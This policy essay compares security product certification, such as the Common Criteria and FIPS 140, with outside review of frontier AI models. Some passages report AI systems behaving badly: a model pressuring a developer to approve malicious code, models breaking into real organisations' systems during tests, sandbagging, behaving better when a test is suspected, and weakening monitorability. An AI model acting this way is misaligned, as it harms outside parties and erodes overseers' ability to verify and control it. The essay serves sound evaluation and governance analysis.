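Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 without publishing any measurement showing that certified products were no safer than others. It has since developed principles-based assurance, in which assessors weigh evidence about how a vendor designs, builds and maintains a product instead of only testing one version against a fixed list. Britain kept product certification for smart meters, which are in millions of homes and which customers can't inspect or easily replace. The 2019 decision is therefore better evidence that certification suits some products badly than that it doesn't work.

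The European Union built its first EU-wide cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria. The United States still requires evaluated products for national-security systems. In 2006 GAO considered extending that rule to all federal systems and warned that this could further strain the US evaluation scheme's resources. Ten of the agencies it surveyed were already buying evaluated products for systems the rule didn't cover. They evidently saw some value in the certificates, though they may also have been using them to simplify purchasing.

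None of these decisions was based on a good measurement of whether certification works. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing total numbers of findings, flaws and fixes, which would not reveal any vendor's secrets. The Defense Department agreed and said NIAP had started looking into it. Years later, Řezník and Švenda, who work with certified products and certification data, were still urging certification bodies to assess regularly how certification affects product security. They believe it raises the general standard, but think its effect still needs to be measured.

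### What certification catches and what it misses

Certification is good at finding errors when the evaluators know the right answer in advance, such as an algorithm that gives a wrong result, a missing required function, or a manual that doesn't match the product. Figures from the CMVP and GAO suggest that such errors are common in products that their vendors consider finished. Patel adds that vulnerability analysis reliably finds flaws that take little effort to find and known flaws in components, provided that the vendor lists those components honestly. The PIN terminal and the encrypted USB drives showed that certification doesn't always meet even this low standard.

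Laboratory evaluation is much less reliable when finding the flaw takes a new idea, as with ROCA, a very precise measurement, as with EUCLEAK, or millions of samples, as with the Taiwanese smart cards. It also can't find flaws in the requirements. If they allow a fixed key or a suspect random number generator, a laboratory that follows them will pass the product. Repeating the same kind of evaluation doesn't help much with any of these problems. People outside the certification system found the flaws by other methods, such as collecting millions of public keys or comparing documents from hundreds of vendors. These methods worked only because the keys and documents were public, and people used them after the products had been certified.

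## How far the comparison carries to AI models

Security laboratories do their best work when they know the right answer in advance, which reviewers of AI models seldom do. These reviewers also face difficulties that don't arise in testing firewalls, though they have a few advantages over the firewall laboratories.

### Claims that no test can settle

Patel finds it unclear what a written requirement should state or what a prescribed test would look like, even for a classifier, a model that only sorts inputs into categories. People discover a classifier's typical failures, such as mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of input, only by using or attacking it, so a committee can't list them beforehand. A frontier model that writes code, answers medical questions and operates a computer is even harder to specify.

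AI developers write documents that resemble a Security Target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, for instance, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) is low. As in a Security Target, the company under review chooses the claims. But a laboratory can't settle claims like these with a pass-or-fail test. An outsider can only read the argument, look for gaps and decide whether it is convincing.

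Evaluators don't agree on how to audit AI models either, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents help auditors no more than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Such a team would probably be much larger than the whole staff of the CMVP.

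The hacking test in the June order is easier to specify, because testers can set up a computer with a known weakness and record whether the model breaks in. It is harder to decide how much hacking ability should bring a model under review.

### Abilities that testers may not find

A firewall that applies a rule correctly today will normally do so tomorrow, but a model may fail a task and succeed at it on the next attempt. It may also do much better with clearer instructions, more time or extra software. Test results therefore show only the minimum a model can do.

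Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a particular break-in each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to attack a model has a 0.5% chance of success, a tester who makes 100 attempts has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance. Taiwan's identity cards posed a similar problem, but researchers needed a huge database of keys to study them, whereas anyone with enough computing time can run a model again.

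Better tools also increase what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, gave AI agents internet access in its hacking tests because real attackers would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such tests also normally run without the safeguards that ship with released models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Both steps give testers a better measure of a model's full ability, but customers keep building better tools after release, so a model can become more capable in practice while its weights stay the same.

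A model might also hide what it can do, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report considers sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophic harm. One limit the report lists for its analysis is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models often suspect that they are in a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A firewall with the same settings handles traffic the same way in a laboratory as in an office, so its test results apply to the office. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results may not apply to ordinary use.

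In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce measured a related effect by giving models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't.

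Developers often supervise an AI agent with a second model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow such a monitor to catch bad behaviour and found that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected.

Test awareness also makes better evaluation results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Customers would benefit only from improved training.

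Chiodo's answer is to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. This objection is strongest before release, when no customers have used the model. Reviewers could still sample its use by the developer's staff, if the developer let them.

### Harm before release

Governments could require certification before purchase because a firewall does no harm to an agency until it is installed. An AI model can cause harm inside the company that trains it, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. On 15 July 2026, the date that Anthropic's risk report covers, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. A review just before public release would not have covered that model.

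METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that repeated assessments of a whole company look "much more promising" for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR has an interest in the method it developed, but the method is plainly better suited to internal use than a review at release. It is less suited to misuse by customers, which can start only once they have access.

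Testing AI models can also harm outsiders, a risk that rarely arises in firewall laboratories. After the incident with the software developer, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the end of September. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

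Open-weight models also differ from security products in that nobody can recall them, so their reviewers have only one chance to find a serious problem.

### Advantages over firewall laboratories

AI reviewers deal with a handful of frontier developers, compared with the hundred or so vendors that have encryption modules under test. Most of these developers already work with government testers. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to pre-deployment testing by CAISI and AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says the work will include assessing safeguards as well as models. With so few developers, reviewers can learn how each one works and apply that knowledge to its next model.

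Common Criteria results also have a wider audience than reviews of AI models. Buyers in 36 countries rely on the certificates, so the result has to fit on a certificate that anyone can use. Patel complains that this reduces everything the evaluators learned to the word "certified" and hides which requirements they tested thoroughly. Patel suggests graded or machine-readable certificates but doubts that purchasers would read them. American reviewers of AI models report mainly to their own government, which can read the full findings and ask questions, but the public currently gets less information about the models than a firewall buyer gets about a certified product.

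The third advantage is automation. A tester can run thousands of tasks on a model and repeat them after every update, without the improvised equipment that some firewall tests need. Software can also search the records afterwards. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like the four break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, then had its Claude model review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. Anthropic found no other cases as severe. Automated searches can still miss incidents if their scope is too narrow. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access.

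### What outside evaluators can establish

METR is a useful example of current outside evaluation because it publishes its working terms. It says it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Unlike a Common Criteria laboratory, it therefore doesn't depend on fees from developers.

METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was small and preliminary, and it covered only the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

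In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument without testing any models, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

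METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much reassurance the review can give. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that a review would report low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If the review would report low risk only 5% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall below 1%.

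In November, METR published two documents from an assessment with much greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

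Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is the most serious, because an AI developer that refuses to cooperate with METR can still release its model, whereas a firewall vendor that refuses to cooperate gets no certificate.

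Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access that employees have. That would allow a much closer look than 10 days of testing. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko the proposal was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei said Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Outsiders would have trouble telling which of these reasons was behind a redaction.

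### What others have learned from security regimes

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* collects case studies from fields such as civil aviation. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the one on computer security, *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*. He considers standards backed by testing the field's closest thing to an answer in sixty years, but "at best a partial success". He sees politics and policy in the history of their failures, and expects that history to show how AI standards will succeed and fail. The tachograph dispute and the banks' secrecy over PIN terminals support his point about politics and policy, since better test methods alone would not have solved either problem.

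*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, studied seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps in their security. The June order gives a capable agency the lead and provides for testing, but developers can't read the threshold, and the order has no penalties.

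The researchers compared four ways to make AI developers improve their security:

| Approach | Why developers would comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law with penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
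| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues recommend choosing an approach according to how dangerous one expects AI to become, with strict government-led rules if catastrophic harm is plausible. Authorisation for federal use is closest to the rules that made FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria compulsory. Mitch and colleagues warn that demanding requirements could drive AI developers away from government work. Firewall vendors accepted such requirements to sell to the government, but frontier developers probably depend less on federal customers.

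Their study is about protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage, which is a different problem from judging what a model will do. An inspector can check who has access to the weights and whether the company investigates alarms. So a list of requirements can work well for a developer's security even if Patel is right that nobody knows how to write one for a model's behaviour.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the June order's aims but criticises it for having the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, so that no outside expert could catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they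 don't depend on AI developers' money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

The federation admits that assessors would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have staff, contracts and secure buildings. Its proposal would end the developer's influence over the assessor, but the government would still have influence. The Defense Department would appoint the assessors, and it is in a dispute with Anthropic.

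Patel and METR have a more basic disagreement with the order, about what to assess. For software that changes weekly, Patel suggests a scheme might certify the process that produces each version and spot-check some versions, or certify a small stable core and let the rest change. Patel cautions that both options give up part of what a certificate now means. The first option resembles METR's repeated assessments of a whole company, whereas the June order and the federation's proposal focus on individual models.

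Ciaran Martin, who founded the British agency that stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, has suggested matching scrutiny to the stakes. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Podcast Explores Cybersecurity Lessons for AI Governance*, his model is cybersecurity, which uses different approaches for different organizations, from small businesses to national infrastructure. Mitch and colleagues likewise want requirements to be proportionate to a company's risk and capacity. This is difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows a model's risk until somebody has tested it.

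### The case against a release gate

A release gate bars developers from releasing a model until reviewers approve it. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. The harm to small firms would be limited if the gate covered only a handful of frontier developers, but a fixed threshold would gradually cover more small firms as training became cheaper.

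Mandatory review could also delay people who would use a model to protect their own systems. If attackers will get an equally capable model from another source in 180 days, defenders who get the new model at once have 180 days to find and fix weaknesses. A 30-day review leaves them 150 days, and the 90-day review in the May draft would have left only 90. If attackers have no other source and must wait for this model's general release, a delay harms defenders much less, and early access gives trusted partners a head start. A small hospital that isn't a trusted partner loses time in the first case and gains no head start in the second. The strength of this objection depends on how far rival and open-weight models lag behind the model under review, which changes from month to month.

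Government approval could also give the public more confidence than the tests justify, as the word "certified" did for encrypted USB drives. If METR can't be sure that it would detect a higher risk, a government team working for 30 days may not be sure either. Mandatory approval would also depend on testing continuing without interruption. If the law had required AISI's approval during its pause, officials would have had to hold back every affected model or approve some without the riskiest tests. AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but wants to help develop best practice that could later become formal standards.

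But without a gate, reviewers depend on the developer's goodwill. Aircraft manufacturers hand over their evidence because the regulator can withhold approval, and METR has no comparable power. The objections are also weaker for some models than for others. If a model runs on the developer's servers, a long delay is harder to justify, because reviewers can keep testing the model after release and the developer can withdraw it if reviewers find a serious fault. With open weights, every problem that reviewers miss stays in circulation, so a gate would do the most good for those models. According to press reports of the officials' plan, the American review will exempt them.
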